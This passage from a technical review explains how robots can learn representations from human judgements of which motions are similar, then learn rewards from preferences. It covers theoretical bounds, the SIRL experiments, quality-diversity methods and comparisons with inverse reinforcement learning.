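different ways, which is far fewer than the $k!$ ways of ordering $k$ items with no geometry behind them. Taking logarithms and adding up over all $n$ items gives a minimum that grows in proportion to $dn \log n$.

For 100 items in 4 dimensions, $dn\log n$ is about 1,840 with natural logarithms and 2,660 with logarithms to base 2. These figures give only the order of magnitude because the formula leaves out a constant. Adding up the exact numbers of rankings gives a minimum of about 3,250 answers, which is less than 1 per cent of the 485,100 possible anchored questions. A question without an anchor has three possible answers and can carry up to 1.58 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 2,050.

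This minimum applies even if nobody makes mistakes and the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that well-chosen questions can settle every comparison with a number of answers of the same order as the minimum. Their simulations with up to 30 items support this, but they have not proved it. A simple sorting method that ignores the geometry is guaranteed to settle all the comparisons, but it would take up to about 66,000 answers for 100 items.

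Random questions are much less efficient if the goal is to settle every comparison. The robot can't infer some near-ties from other answers, so it has to ask about them directly, and a random draw is likely to miss a few. In four dimensions, the robot would have to ask at least 84 per cent of the questions about a new item to have even a 50 per cent chance of settling how the others rank by similarity to it. Jamieson and Nowak prove that the total number of random questions needed grows with the cube of the number of items, as does the number of possible questions.

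A robot rarely needs to get every near-tie right, however. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, set the easier goal of predicting new answers well on average. They also allow for mistakes, as long as the correct answer to each question is more likely than the wrong one. With $m$ random answers, the prediction error exceeds the best achievable error by at most roughly

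$$C\sqrt{\frac{dn \log n}{m}}$$

where $C$ depends on the loss function and on how far the items spread out. Doubling the number of items therefore slightly more than doubles the answers required, and halving the excess error quadruples them.

The formula is a poor guide to how many answers to collect. Suppose the 100 items all lie within a distance of 1 from their centre. The theorem then requires more than 50 million answers, over 100 times the number of distinct questions, to guarantee an average logistic loss within 0.1 of the best possible (guessing gives a loss of 0.69). Real data should need far fewer, because the proof covers the worst case and uses loose constants.

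Predicting answers is also easier than recovering positions. To recover positions, Jain and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly how the chance of each answer depends on the difference between the two squared distances. The percentage of each answer then determines the size of these differences, not only their order. Adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged, but Jain and colleagues prove that only one choice of number is consistent with points in $d$ dimensions when there are at least $d+3$ items. For example, three evenly spaced points on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 5, which are the squared sides of a triangle, so the points no longer lie on a line.

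The estimated layout therefore approaches the true one as answers accumulate, though it may be rotated, mirrored or shifted. Jain and colleagues do not say how quickly this happens, and nobody knows the exact formula for a real person's mistakes.

### Fixed items and new trajectories

All these results concern a fixed set of items. As Vankadara and colleagues define the problem, the learner knows the items only through the comparisons, so each new item needs its own answers. By the counting argument above, ranking 99 existing items by their closeness to a new one in four dimensions takes at least 44 answers. A robot that considers thousands of possible motions before moving cannot ask that many questions about each one.

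SIRL instead learns a function that places any trajectory, so the number of answers it needs depends on how complicated that function is, and not directly on the number of trajectories. It does not necessarily need fewer answers. A layout of 100 items in four dimensions has 400 coordinates, while even a linear map from the robot arm's 2,037 numbers to a six-number representation has 12,222 weights. Many functions can place the training trajectories identically but place new ones differently. The uniqueness theorems do not help to choose between these functions, so a researcher has to test the network on trajectories it has not seen.

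### Why the answers have no direction of value

Similarity answers depend on the distances between trajectories, and those distances do not depend on the reward, so every reward function on the representation fits the answers equally well. This includes a reward $R$ and its negative $-R$, which rank trajectories in opposite orders. The owner who wants her favourite mug kept low and the flatmate who wants his hot meal cleared by a wide margin can give the same similarity answers. A robot trained only on those answers may learn that distance from the laptop matters, but not whether to keep away from the laptop or hover over it.

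More similarity queries cannot determine whether the reward is $R$ or $-R$, because both give every possible answer the same probability. A single preference can be strong evidence. Suppose two trips differ in reward by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the trip with the higher value of $R$ 95 per cent of the time if the reward is $R$, and 5 per cent of the time if it is $-R$. If the robot initially considers both equally likely, one answer makes it 95 per cent sure which is right. It could also learn this from a demonstration or a rating, but it always needs some information about what is better or worse.

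Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that preferences provide information that similarity answers lack. If a reward is a weighted sum of known features and a person ranks items that fill a region, the ranking determines the direction of the weights, including its sign. Among all items at distance 1 from the centre of the region, the best one lies exactly in the direction of the weights. Two people with the same ranking have the same favourite among these items, so their weights must point the same way.

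### Why rotation harms readability but not a linear reward

A rotation turns the whole layout without changing its shape. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix and $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are two embeddings, then

$$\lVert Q\mathbf{x} - Q\mathbf{y} \rVert = \lVert Q(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}) \rVert = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rVert$$

Suppose one representation stores height $h$ and laptop distance $l$. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a representation that stores $(h+l)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h-l)/\sqrt{2}$. The trips $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ have a squared distance of 10 in the original. After the rotation, the second trip becomes $(2.83, 1.41)$, and the squared distance is still 10. Rotation preserves the distance between every pair of trips, so similarity answers cannot distinguish the two representations.

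A linear reward survives because the weights can rotate too. For any weights $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = (Q\mathbf{w}) \cdot (Q\mathbf{x})$$

On a hot-meal morning when only height matters, the weights are $(1, 0)$ in the original representation and $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the rotated one. Both give a reward of $h$. The robot has to learn the weights from preferences anyway, so either pair works equally well. Shifting the layout adds the same constant to every reward, which cancels when the person compares two trips. Shrinking the layout evenly only requires larger weights.

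However, the way the robot learns the weights can make a difference. A common technique keeps weights small by penalizing the sum of their squares, which is 1 for both pairs. Another penalizes the sum of their absolute values, to encourage the robot to use few features. That sum is 1 for the original pair and 1.41 for the rotated pair, so the penalty no longer favours the simple explanation that only height matters.

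The rotation does more harm to readability. The first number in the rotated representation goes up when the mug rises and also when it moves away from the laptop. A designer couldn't give the owner a slider for height alone, because each slider would change both features. The alignment formula of Bobu, Peng and colleagues does not penalize this mixing. Similarity answers can't separate the features, so someone has to label examples, or the designer has to add an assumption, such as that each item scores near zero on most features.

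### How a decisive feature can stay almost invisible

Stretching one axis does change the answers, so in principle they reveal how much each feature counts in a person's sense of distance. But that may be very different from how much it counts in the reward. Suppose the owner's sense of distance is

$$(\text{difference in height})^2 + 0.01 \times (\text{difference in laptop distance})^2$$

with both features measured on scales where trips vary equally. Laptop distance then influences her answer only when two trips are almost tied on height. If both features follow independent bell curves, leaving laptop distance out altogether changes only about 1.1 per cent of the correct answers to anchored questions.

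These are also the answers that the robot can trust least, because people make most of their mistakes on near-ties. Two people disagree about the same triplet so often that an effect on 1 per cent of answers would be very hard to find. Unlimited perfect answers would eventually reveal the effect, though they would never reveal the sign of the reward. A robot with a few hundred noisy answers will probably miss the effect.

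A feature that barely affects similarity judgments may still decide the reward. Someone comparing whole trips could barely notice a slight tilt of the mug, yet that tilt could determine whether the coffee spills. SIRL assumes that behaviours seem similar if and only if they match on the features that matter. This doesn't rule out the problem, because the assumption covers which features matter but not how much each one does.

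If the network does capture such a feature, the feature will have a small scale in the embedding. In the example above, laptop distance appears at a tenth of the scale of height. A reward that depends on laptop distance therefore needs a weight ten times as large, which also magnifies any errors in the embedding tenfold. The penalty on large rewards or weights then discourages relying on the feature that matters most. A network with too few dimensions will drop this feature first, because doing so hardly increases the triplet loss.

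### Letting preferences shape the distances

Ideal-point models assume that each person has an ideal item somewhere in the space and prefers whatever is closer to it. Arias-Castro and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Clyde Coombs. If the owner's ideal is a mug 15 centimetres above the table, she prefers 15 to both 5 and 30. A reward that only rises or only falls with height can't express that preference. When the ideal is very far away, the model behaves almost like a linear reward, because moving closer to the ideal then means moving further in one direction.

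If the items' positions are known and fill a region, only one ideal point fits a person's complete ranking. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that even when the items' positions are unknown, preferences alone determine the layouts of both people and items up to a similarity transformation, in an idealised setting where both are spread over the whole space. So a map could in principle come from preferences instead of similarity queries. In practice, computing one this way is notoriously difficult, and the usual methods often return degenerate layouts.

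Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study a more manageable case. The features of each item are known, but how much they count is not. Person $k$ has an ideal point $\mathbf{u}_k$, and the squared distance from item $\mathbf{x}$ to that ideal is

$$(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_k)^\top M (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_k)$$

Everyone shares the matrix $M$, which sets how much each feature counts and how features interact. Preferences carry information about $M$ because they involve trade-offs. If one trip is 10 centimetres too high and another is 10 centimetres too close to the laptop, the person's choice between them shows which error counts more.

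When people share a matrix $M$, each person needs to supply fewer measurements. With $d$ features, $M$ contains $d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers and each person's ideal contains $d$. For 50 features, one person alone would have to supply 1,325 measurements, while fifty people who share a matrix need about 76 each. These figures assume that each measurement gives the exact difference between two squared distances. For noisy yes-or-no preferences, Canal and colleagues prove a similar result, in which a single person needs on the order of $d^2$ answers, but each person needs on the order of $d$ once there are at least about as many people as features.

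They tested the model on the colour preferences of 48 people, each of whom had judged every pair of 37 colours in both orders. The features were the three coordinates of CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours would match how different they look. A version of the model that kept those distances and learned only the ideal points predicted preferences markedly less well than one that also learned $M$. In the learned $M$, lightness counted for far more than the other two coordinates. These results are direct evidence that features can have different weights in perception and in preference.

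This evidence is limited because nobody asked these 48 people for similarity judgments, so the comparison depends on CIELAB being a good model of how they see colour. Another limit is that the weaker version could only move each person's ideal point. SIRL fits a flexible reward on top of its representation and can give a small feature a large weight, so the mismatch should affect it less.

People may not share one matrix either. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, the shared matrix predicted slightly better than a separate one for each person, but with many answers the separate matrices appeared to do better. In the mug example, if the owner stops caring about the laptop one day, the weight on laptop distance changes. Moving her ideal point cannot represent that change, but SIRL can represent it by setting the weight to zero.

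The two approaches could be combined, since the model of Canal and colleagues needs known features and similarity queries can supply a representation. With six numbers per trajectory, as in SIRL, $M$ has 21 unknowns. By the same count of exact measurements, one person would need to supply 27 measurements, and ten people about eight each. Their preferences could then enlarge a feature that the similarity answers had left too small, provided the representation had kept it.

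## How well has it worked in tests on behaviour?

Bobu and colleagues tested whether a network trained on a few hundred similarity answers keeps the features that matter. They first used simulated people, whose true features they knew exactly, and then ten real people. In simulation, SIRL outperformed every alternative they tried once it had enough answers. With real people, they compared it with only one alternative, which it outperformed by a smaller margin.

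### The simulated worlds

The simpler world, GridRobot, is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory runs from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner in nine states, and ends with the robot holding its cup at one of seven angles. The input is 19 numbers, two coordinates for each state plus the angle. The simulated person cares about four features: the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle.

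JacoRobot simulates a seven-jointed arm on a table, next to a laptop and a human figure. Each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. The four features are the hand's height above the table, how upright the hand is, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from the human figure. For the last feature, the hand counts as closer when it moves in front of the figure than when it moves to the side.

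The simulated person is a short program. Given three trajectories, it computes four features of each and picks the two closest in feature space. Given two trajectories, it picks the one with the higher reward, which is a weighted sum of the same four features. The network trained on these answers receives only the trajectories' raw numbers.

SIRL trained on between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. Bobu and colleagues compared it with four other ways to get a representation:

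- A variational autoencoder learns from the trajectories alone, without any answers.
- A single-preference network learns from the preferences of one imaginary person who weighs all four features equally.
- A multi-preference network learns the rewards of several simulated people at once, using the same early layers for all of them. There was one version with 10 people and one with 50.
- A random network has had no training at all.

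The preference-trained networks received as many answers as SIRL did. In the multi-preference versions, the people split that total equally, so with 1,000 answers and 50 people, each person supplied only 20.

After this first stage, every method learned new rewards from new preferences. SIRL kept its representation frozen, while the others could adjust theirs, because each method did best that way. With adjustable weights, the random network is an ordinary reward network that learns everything from preferences. This makes it a serious baseline, because SIRL is meant to improve on that approach.

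### How they measured success

Feature prediction error measures how well the true features can be predicted from the representation. The researchers freeze the representation and fit a linear regression from its six numbers to the four true features, using 80 per cent of a set of labelled trajectories. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and true features on the other 20 per cent. For example, suppose a trajectory's true features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the regression predicts 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0 and 0.01, so the error for this trajectory is their average, 0.015.

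This measure is close to the recovery error in the alignment formula of Bobu, Peng and colleagues, but here the researchers can compute it because they chose the features themselves. It has no penalty for irrelevant information, so a representation that stored the four features and two useless numbers would still score zero, the best possible score.

Test preference accuracy measures whether the representation helps with learning rewards. The researchers draw 20 random reward functions and train a separate reward network for each, using between 10 and 190 preferences. The score is the percentage of held-out preferences that the networks predict correctly, averaged over the 20 rewards, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

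### Results in simulation

On GridRobot, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error than all the alternatives, with or without autoencoder pre-training. With 1,000 similarity answers it also had the highest preference accuracy. The number of similarity answers made little difference to preference accuracy in this world, which suggests that even 100 were enough.

Bobu and colleagues also looked at which trajectories SIRL placed close together in a simplified version with only the laptop and angle features. One trajectory kept the cup on its side and stayed far from the laptop. Its nearest neighbours shared both properties, even though they took quite different routes. Trajectories with nearly the same route could be placed far apart if they differed in the two features.

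The arm needed more data. With 100 similarity answers, SIRL without pre-training did no better than random, and SIRL with pre-training did about as well as the autoencoder alone. Freezing the representation probably made these results worse. SIRL began to do better than the alternatives with 500 answers, and with 1,000 it beat all of them on both measures.

Pre-training with the autoencoder helped SIRL on GridRobot but not on the arm, probably because the autoencoder on its own did very badly on the arm. A designer can't tell whether pre-training will help without some way of testing the result.

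Surprisingly, the random network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those networks picked up spurious correlations, and that unlearning these can be harder than starting from nothing. It was also hard to know how many people's preferences to train on. On GridRobot, using ten people gave a lower feature prediction error than using one or fifty, and with fifty the error was higher than for the random network. On the arm, adding people did not reliably help. SIRL avoids this choice because the similarity judgments it learns from do not depend on any particular person's reward.

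### How much the simulations can show

The simulated person was almost ideal for SIRL, which assumes that people judge similarity by distance in a space of features. The program did exactly that, presumably using straight-line distance. A representation that fits its answers must therefore exist, because four of the six numbers can copy the true features and the other two can stay at zero. The simulations show that training can find something close to this representation from raw trajectories, but they are not evidence that real people judge similarity by distance in a feature space.

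We also learn little from these tests about how the method works in new surroundings. GridRobot can't show what happens when someone moves the laptop, because its input leaves out the positions of the objects. The objects have to stay where they are for the task to be learnable, and a network can do well by memorising which squares are near the laptop. There are also very few trajectories. If the robot moves one square at a time along rows and columns, nine states leave no room for detours, so there are only 70 routes between two given corners, or 490 trajectories with the seven angles. A thousand triples drawn from 490 trajectories would show each one about six times.

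The arm's input includes the positions of objects, but the training and test questions came from the same pool of trajectories. Bobu and colleagues call the learned rewards "more generalizable", and their results show that the rewards work for new comparisons of the same kind, which is an easier test than a rearranged kitchen would be.

The robot did not plan a motion with its learned reward in either simulation. Ranking random pairs correctly is easier than planning well, because a planner looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted reward and may find one whose reward the network badly overestimates.

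### Ten people and a robot arm

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues simplified the arm's environment to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and removed the human figure. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. Participants saw drawings of each trajectory on a screen and could rotate the view and replay the motions.

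The researchers first described the two features and gave examples of preferences someone might have. After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. The researchers then assigned each person a scenario, such as a smoky kitchen in which the robot should stay high above the table, and asked 100 preference queries about it. They used SIRL to train one shared representation on all 1,000 similarity answers. They then fitted a separate reward for each person to 70 per cent of that person's preference answers and tested it on the remaining 30 per cent, repeating this over 50 random splits.

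The test compared SIRL only with the random network, which had been the best realistic alternative in simulation. SIRL's feature prediction error was about half as large, a highly significant difference (two-sided t-test, p < .0001). This is a real gain, but even with 1,000 human answers, SIRL still had about half the error of a network that had learned nothing.

Preference accuracy rose less, and Bobu and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in simulation. They compared the methods in three conditions. The "real" condition used everyone's similarity answers and each person's own preferences. In the "held-out" condition, the representation came from the other nine people's similarity answers and was then used to learn the remaining person's reward. The "simulated" condition kept the human similarity answers but replaced the preferences with 70 computed ones for each of ten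 rewards.

| Preferences | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation due to method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6.0175 | .0246 | 25% |
| Held-out | 4.7547 | .0427 | 21% |
| Simulated | 16.1068 | < .001 | 47% |

The F value compares the gap between the two methods with the spread of results within each method. The p value is the probability of an F at least that large if the methods were equally good. The last column is calculated from F. All three results remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests, but the result for real preferences does so by only 0.0004.

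The held-out condition is the most encouraging, because accuracy was almost the same as in the real condition. If further tests confirm this, a new owner could skip the similarity queries and use a representation already trained by other people. Both methods did slightly better with simulated preferences, which suggests that people's preference answers were noisy too.

SIRL also did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features than it did overall. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the representation had entangled height with distance from the laptop. If so, a reward that depends on both features could be easier to learn than a reward that depends on only one.

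### Problems with the user study

The comparison was not equal in effort, because SIRL received 1,000 similarity answers that the random network did not. The natural alternative would have been to ask each participant 100 more preference queries and give the answers to the random network. The difference matters less in the held-out condition, where the new person does the same amount of work under either method, but somebody still has to answer the similarity queries.

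Participants also knew what to look for, because the researchers had explained the two features to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that in doing so they "almost 'engineered'" people's internal representations. Some participants still found the queries hard, because of the viewpoint or because they had to trade one feature off against the other. The study shows that a network can recover two features that people have just heard about, but not whether it could discover features that nobody had mentioned, which matters more for a household robot.

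The researchers could also have built a reward from two hand-written features, height and laptop distance, which they could compute directly. This would have shown the best accuracy achievable with 70 preferences. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the representation and how much from inconsistent preferences.

Neither the simulations nor the user study included an inverse reinforcement learning baseline. The multi-preference network comes from work on learning several rewards from demonstrations, but here it learned from preferences. The experiments therefore don't directly test whether 100 similarity answers are more useful than, say, ten demonstrations.

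With 18 degrees of freedom, the statistical tests treat the twenty results as independent, although in the real and held-out conditions the same ten people appear under both methods. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so this may understate the case for SIRL. But the ten results in the real condition all depend on representations trained on the same 1,000 answers. The p values reflect how much results varied from person to person, not how much they would change if ten different people had supplied the similarity answers.

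### Using similarity answers to search for variety

Researchers have also used similarity judgments outside reward learning, in quality diversity algorithms. These algorithms search for many good solutions that differ from one another. For instance, a walking robot that has many gaits can switch to another one when it damages a leg. MAP-Elites, a popular algorithm of this kind, divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it has found for each. Instead of defining that space by hand, researchers can use a representation learned from similarity judgments.

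Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced QDHF in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. The method uses a triplet loss to learn the space from anchored similarity questions. A program measures quality, so their experiments test the similarity stage but not reward learning.

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on three tasks. Two involve behaviour, and in both a program answered the similarity questions. One task is to find ways for a flat, ten-jointed arm to reach as many positions as possible, and the program gave 1,000 answers based on where the arm's tip ended up. The other is to steer a small robot to as many places as possible in a maze, and the program gave 200 answers based on the robot's final position. They compared QDHF with AURORA, a method that learns the space from the data without human input, and with a search that used the true positions.

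The table gives the QD score, which adds up the quality of the best solution in each cell, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scoring always uses cells defined by the true positions. "Everything found" counts all solutions found during the search, and "final collection" counts only those the algorithm kept.

| | AURORA (best of four versions) | QDHF | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, everything found | 53.0 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
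| Arm, final collection | 18.3 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, everything found | 40.0 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, final collection | 22.9 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

The similarity answers made a large difference on the arm but hardly mattered in the maze, where AURORA found nearly as much as QDHF and kept a collection that scored about the same. QDHF's final collection covered slightly more of the maze, with 27 per cent of the cells against 24 per cent for AURORA.

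Both tasks were easier than they look, because the right answer was a weighted sum of the inputs and the network, a linear map, only had to find the weights. For the arm, Ding and colleagues gave the network the sines and cosines of the angles at which the arm's segments point, and adding these up gives the position of the tip. For the maze, they gave it the robot's position at every step, including the last. AURORA received the same inputs, so the comparison with it is fair, but SIRL had to work from much less convenient ones.

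When QDHF asked all 1,000 questions at the start, about randomly generated arm positions, its score for everything found was 54.5. The score rose to 72.5 when it spread the same number of questions over four rounds and asked about the solutions it had found so far. The early solutions were mostly poor, and a representation learned from them did not describe the better ones well. This result is useful for reward learning because SIRL also asks all its questions at the start, about random trajectories, and may have the same problem once a robot begins to plan motions that score highly.

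Ding and colleagues also reversed some of the program's answers to test how well the method handles mistakes. With 5 per cent reversed, the arm's score for everything found barely changed. It fell to 68.3 with 10 per cent reversed and to 62.6 with 20 per cent, still above AURORA's score. Real people's answers may be noisier than that, given how often people disagreed in the tests by Tamuz and colleagues.

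Their third task was to generate varied images from a text prompt. The 10,000 similarity answers came from DreamSim, a model that other researchers had trained on about 20,000 image triplets labelled by people. For prompts that described a single subject, raters on a crowdsourcing site found QDHF's images more diverse 67 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for the best-fitting images from ordinary random generation. They preferred QDHF's set 58 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the other set. This is the best evidence that people notice QDHF's variety. However, the comparison did not include a diversity search without similarity answers, so some of the advantage may come from the search itself.

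### A larger test on walking robots

DivHF, which Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, works on whole trajectories and is closer to SIRL. The tests use four simulated walking robots, and the aim is to find gaits that use the feet in different proportions. The method asks a person to name the most similar pair and the most different pair in each triple, which puts all three distances in order. In these tests, a program answered instead of a person for all 25,000 triples, using the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground.

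Wang and colleagues trained the network with a Bradley–Terry model of the answers and, separately, with a hinge loss like the one in QDHF. They also trained an autoencoder without any answers. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of new triples for which the network got both pairs right, where guessing would give 17 per cent. The figures in brackets are the QD scores a diversity search reached with each representation, as a percentage of its score with the true foot-contact times.

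| Robot | Autoencoder | Hinge loss | DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% (29%) | 36% (31%) | 56% (33%) |
| Walker2D | 25% (30%) | 56% (53%) | 66% (50%) |
| Ant | 37% (3%) | 61% (33%) | 72% (35%) |
| Humanoid | 25% (40%) | 31% (29%) | 31% (48%) |

On all four robots, similarity answers gave the network information that the autoencoder missed. But even with 25,000 error-free answers, the searches reached only a third to a half of the score possible with the true measure. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 70 hours to supply that many. Wang and colleagues also tried 10,000 and 50,000 answers, and report that too few led to poor performance.

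SIRL uses a hinge loss. In the comparison of loss functions, modelling the probability of each answer gave clearly better accuracy than a hinge loss on three of the robots and made almost no difference on the Humanoid. This is some of the most direct evidence available on which loss to use for networks that embed whole trajectories. However, the answers came from a program that never makes mistakes, so the results don't show which loss works better when people make errors.

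Higher accuracy did not always lead to a better search. On HalfCheetah, DivHF predicted 56 per cent of triples correctly, and the search that used it reached 33 per cent of the best possible score. A simpler network with a simpler loss predicted only 35 per cent correctly, but the search that used it reached 54 per cent. Choosing a representation only by how well it predicts similarity answers could therefore mean choosing the wrong one.

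### Later work and replications

No replication or larger study of SIRL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), which used the same symmetric triplet loss with more participants but did not ask them which options were similar. Twenty-five people chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot to use as signals, browsing up to a hundred options at a time. The method treated two options that a person had tried out as similar to each other and different from one the person had ignored, and also treated two ignored options as similar to each other and different from one tried out.

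In a second study with 42 new people, the resulting features worked better for learning preferences than features from self-supervised training. This suggests that a triplet loss can extract useful, transferable features from real people's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for similarity queries, because clicks partly reflect what people like. The method also counts two ignored sounds as alike, even if someone skipped one for being too loud and the other for being too quiet.

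Dennler and colleagues deliberately avoided similarity queries because they see them as a separate chore that users may have little motivation to do. Some recent work on robot features uses language instead. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people correct the robot in ordinary sentences and a language model edits the robot's list of features. The paper's baselines all use language models too, so it doesn't compare this approach with similarity queries. SIRL's study with ten participants therefore remains the main evidence on how well a robot can learn rewards from a representation trained on people's own judgments of which motions are alike.

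## How does the approach compare with inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based reward learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and preference-based reward learning fit a reward directly to what people do or choose. Similarity queries can't replace that data, so for a single task they are extra work. They can be worth it when several people or tasks depend on the same features.

### Learning from demonstrations

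In IRL, the robot watches someone do a task and looks for a reward function that explains what she did. Many reward functions will. A function that gives every trajectory the same reward makes any behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with every demonstration and useless for planning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this ambiguity by modelling the probability of each demonstration. In the common version with a weighted sum of features, the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory $\xi$ is

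$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(\xi')}}$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features, $\mathbf{w}$ contains their weights, and the sum runs over every trajectory she could have shown. The robot adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each adjustment is proportional to the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features that the model predicts, so learning stops when the two averages match, a condition researchers call feature matching.

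Suppose the robot arm can carry the mug low or high, and near the laptop or far from it, which gives four possible trips. The owner demonstrates ten trips. Nine are low, and eight are far from the laptop. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that half the trips will be low and half will be far. Learning therefore lowers the weight on height and raises the weight on distance. It stops when the weights reach −2.20 and 1.39, where the model predicts that 90 per cent of trips will be low and 80 per cent will be far.

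Other distributions over the four trips have the same averages. For example, out of ten trips, the owner might make seven low and far, two low and near, one high and far, and none high and near. The formula above gives the distribution with the most entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the averages. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later version as the most popular formulation of IRL. It handles environments with random events, which a person can't base her actions on until they happen.

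Now suppose the owner passes far from the laptop in only five of the ten trips. The weight on distance comes out as zero. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the mug low. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature $i$ its own attention level $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

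The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$. If that product is zero, the robot can't tell whether the person was indifferent or inattentive.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names one, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while demonstrations without that guidance worsened it by 0.018. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the extra weight the robot gave to the named feature. The robot also needs a list of features that already includes the neglected one. Similarity queries don't need such a list, but a person may overlook a feature when answering them too.

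### Learning from preferences

Preference-based reward learning asks people to judge trajectories instead of producing them, and usually fits the same Bradley–Terry model as SIRL's second stage. Unlike SIRL, a standard neural-network method trains the whole network on preferences, including the part that represents the features.

A preference usually rules out fewer rewards than a demonstration does. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of height and distance from the laptop, each either 0 or 1, and the owner never makes mistakes. If she prefers a low trip near the laptop to a high trip far from it, the robot learns that the two weights add up to less than zero, which rules out half of the possible weight combinations. If she instead demonstrates a low, far trip as the best of the four possible trips, the robot learns that the weight on height is not positive and the weight on distance is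 not negative, which rules out three quarters of the combinations.

A preference query shows the person both options, which is an advantage over a demonstration, where the robot has to guess which alternatives the person considered. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this as a general trade-off in reward learning. An implicit set of options can be far larger than any set the robot could show, but the robot may infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about which options the set contains.

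### Comparing the three methods

The table shows similarity queries together with the preference queries that must follow them.

| | IRL | Preference-based reward learning | Similarity queries, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Performs the task, sometimes by guiding the robot's arm | Picks the better of two motions | Picks the two most alike of three motions, then answers preference queries |
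| What the method assumes about the person | She acts roughly to maximise her reward, and the robot knows her options | Her choices follow a logistic function of the difference in reward | Motions seem alike to her if and only if they match on the features that matter, and her preferences follow the logistic function |
| The most one answer can carry | 13.3 bits if she chooses among 10,000 trajectories | 1 bit | 1.58 bits for a similarity answer, 1 bit for a preference |
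| What the robot recovers | A reward | A reward | A representation with no direction of value, then a reward |
| What transfers | The reward, to new situations where the same features and weights apply | The same | The representation, to new people and tasks with the same features, as well as each reward |
| What happens if a feature is missing | The robot attributes its effect to other features or to noise | The same | The same, and more preferences can't restore the feature while the representation is frozen |

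The bit figures are upper limits, and inconsistent answers carry much less information. If two motions differ in reward by 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, so her answer can carry at most 0.16 bits. If people split 53, 34 and 13 per cent over the three pairs in a similarity query, as in the earlier softmax example, an answer can carry at most 0.19 bits. A demonstration loses information in the same way when the person's hand slips or her attention wanders.

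A similarity answer reduces uncertainty about the representation, while a preference reduces uncertainty about the reward, so the limit of 1.58 bits doesn't mean that a similarity query is more useful than a preference query. If the robot already knows that only height and laptop distance matter, further similarity answers help little.

Whether a learned reward transfers also depends on whether the environment or the person changes. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a reward built on pre-determined features can transfer between scenarios that share those features. The same reward can therefore be reused in another kitchen with those features, but only the features can be reused for an owner with different preferences.

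### Is a similarity answer a choice about reward?

Jeon and colleagues propose a single formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and assume that people tend to choose options that lead to higher reward:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a preference query, the options are two trajectories and each stands for itself, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, which gives the maximum entropy formula. Switching a robot off also fits, as a choice between the trajectory in which the robot stops where it is and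 the one in which it carries on.

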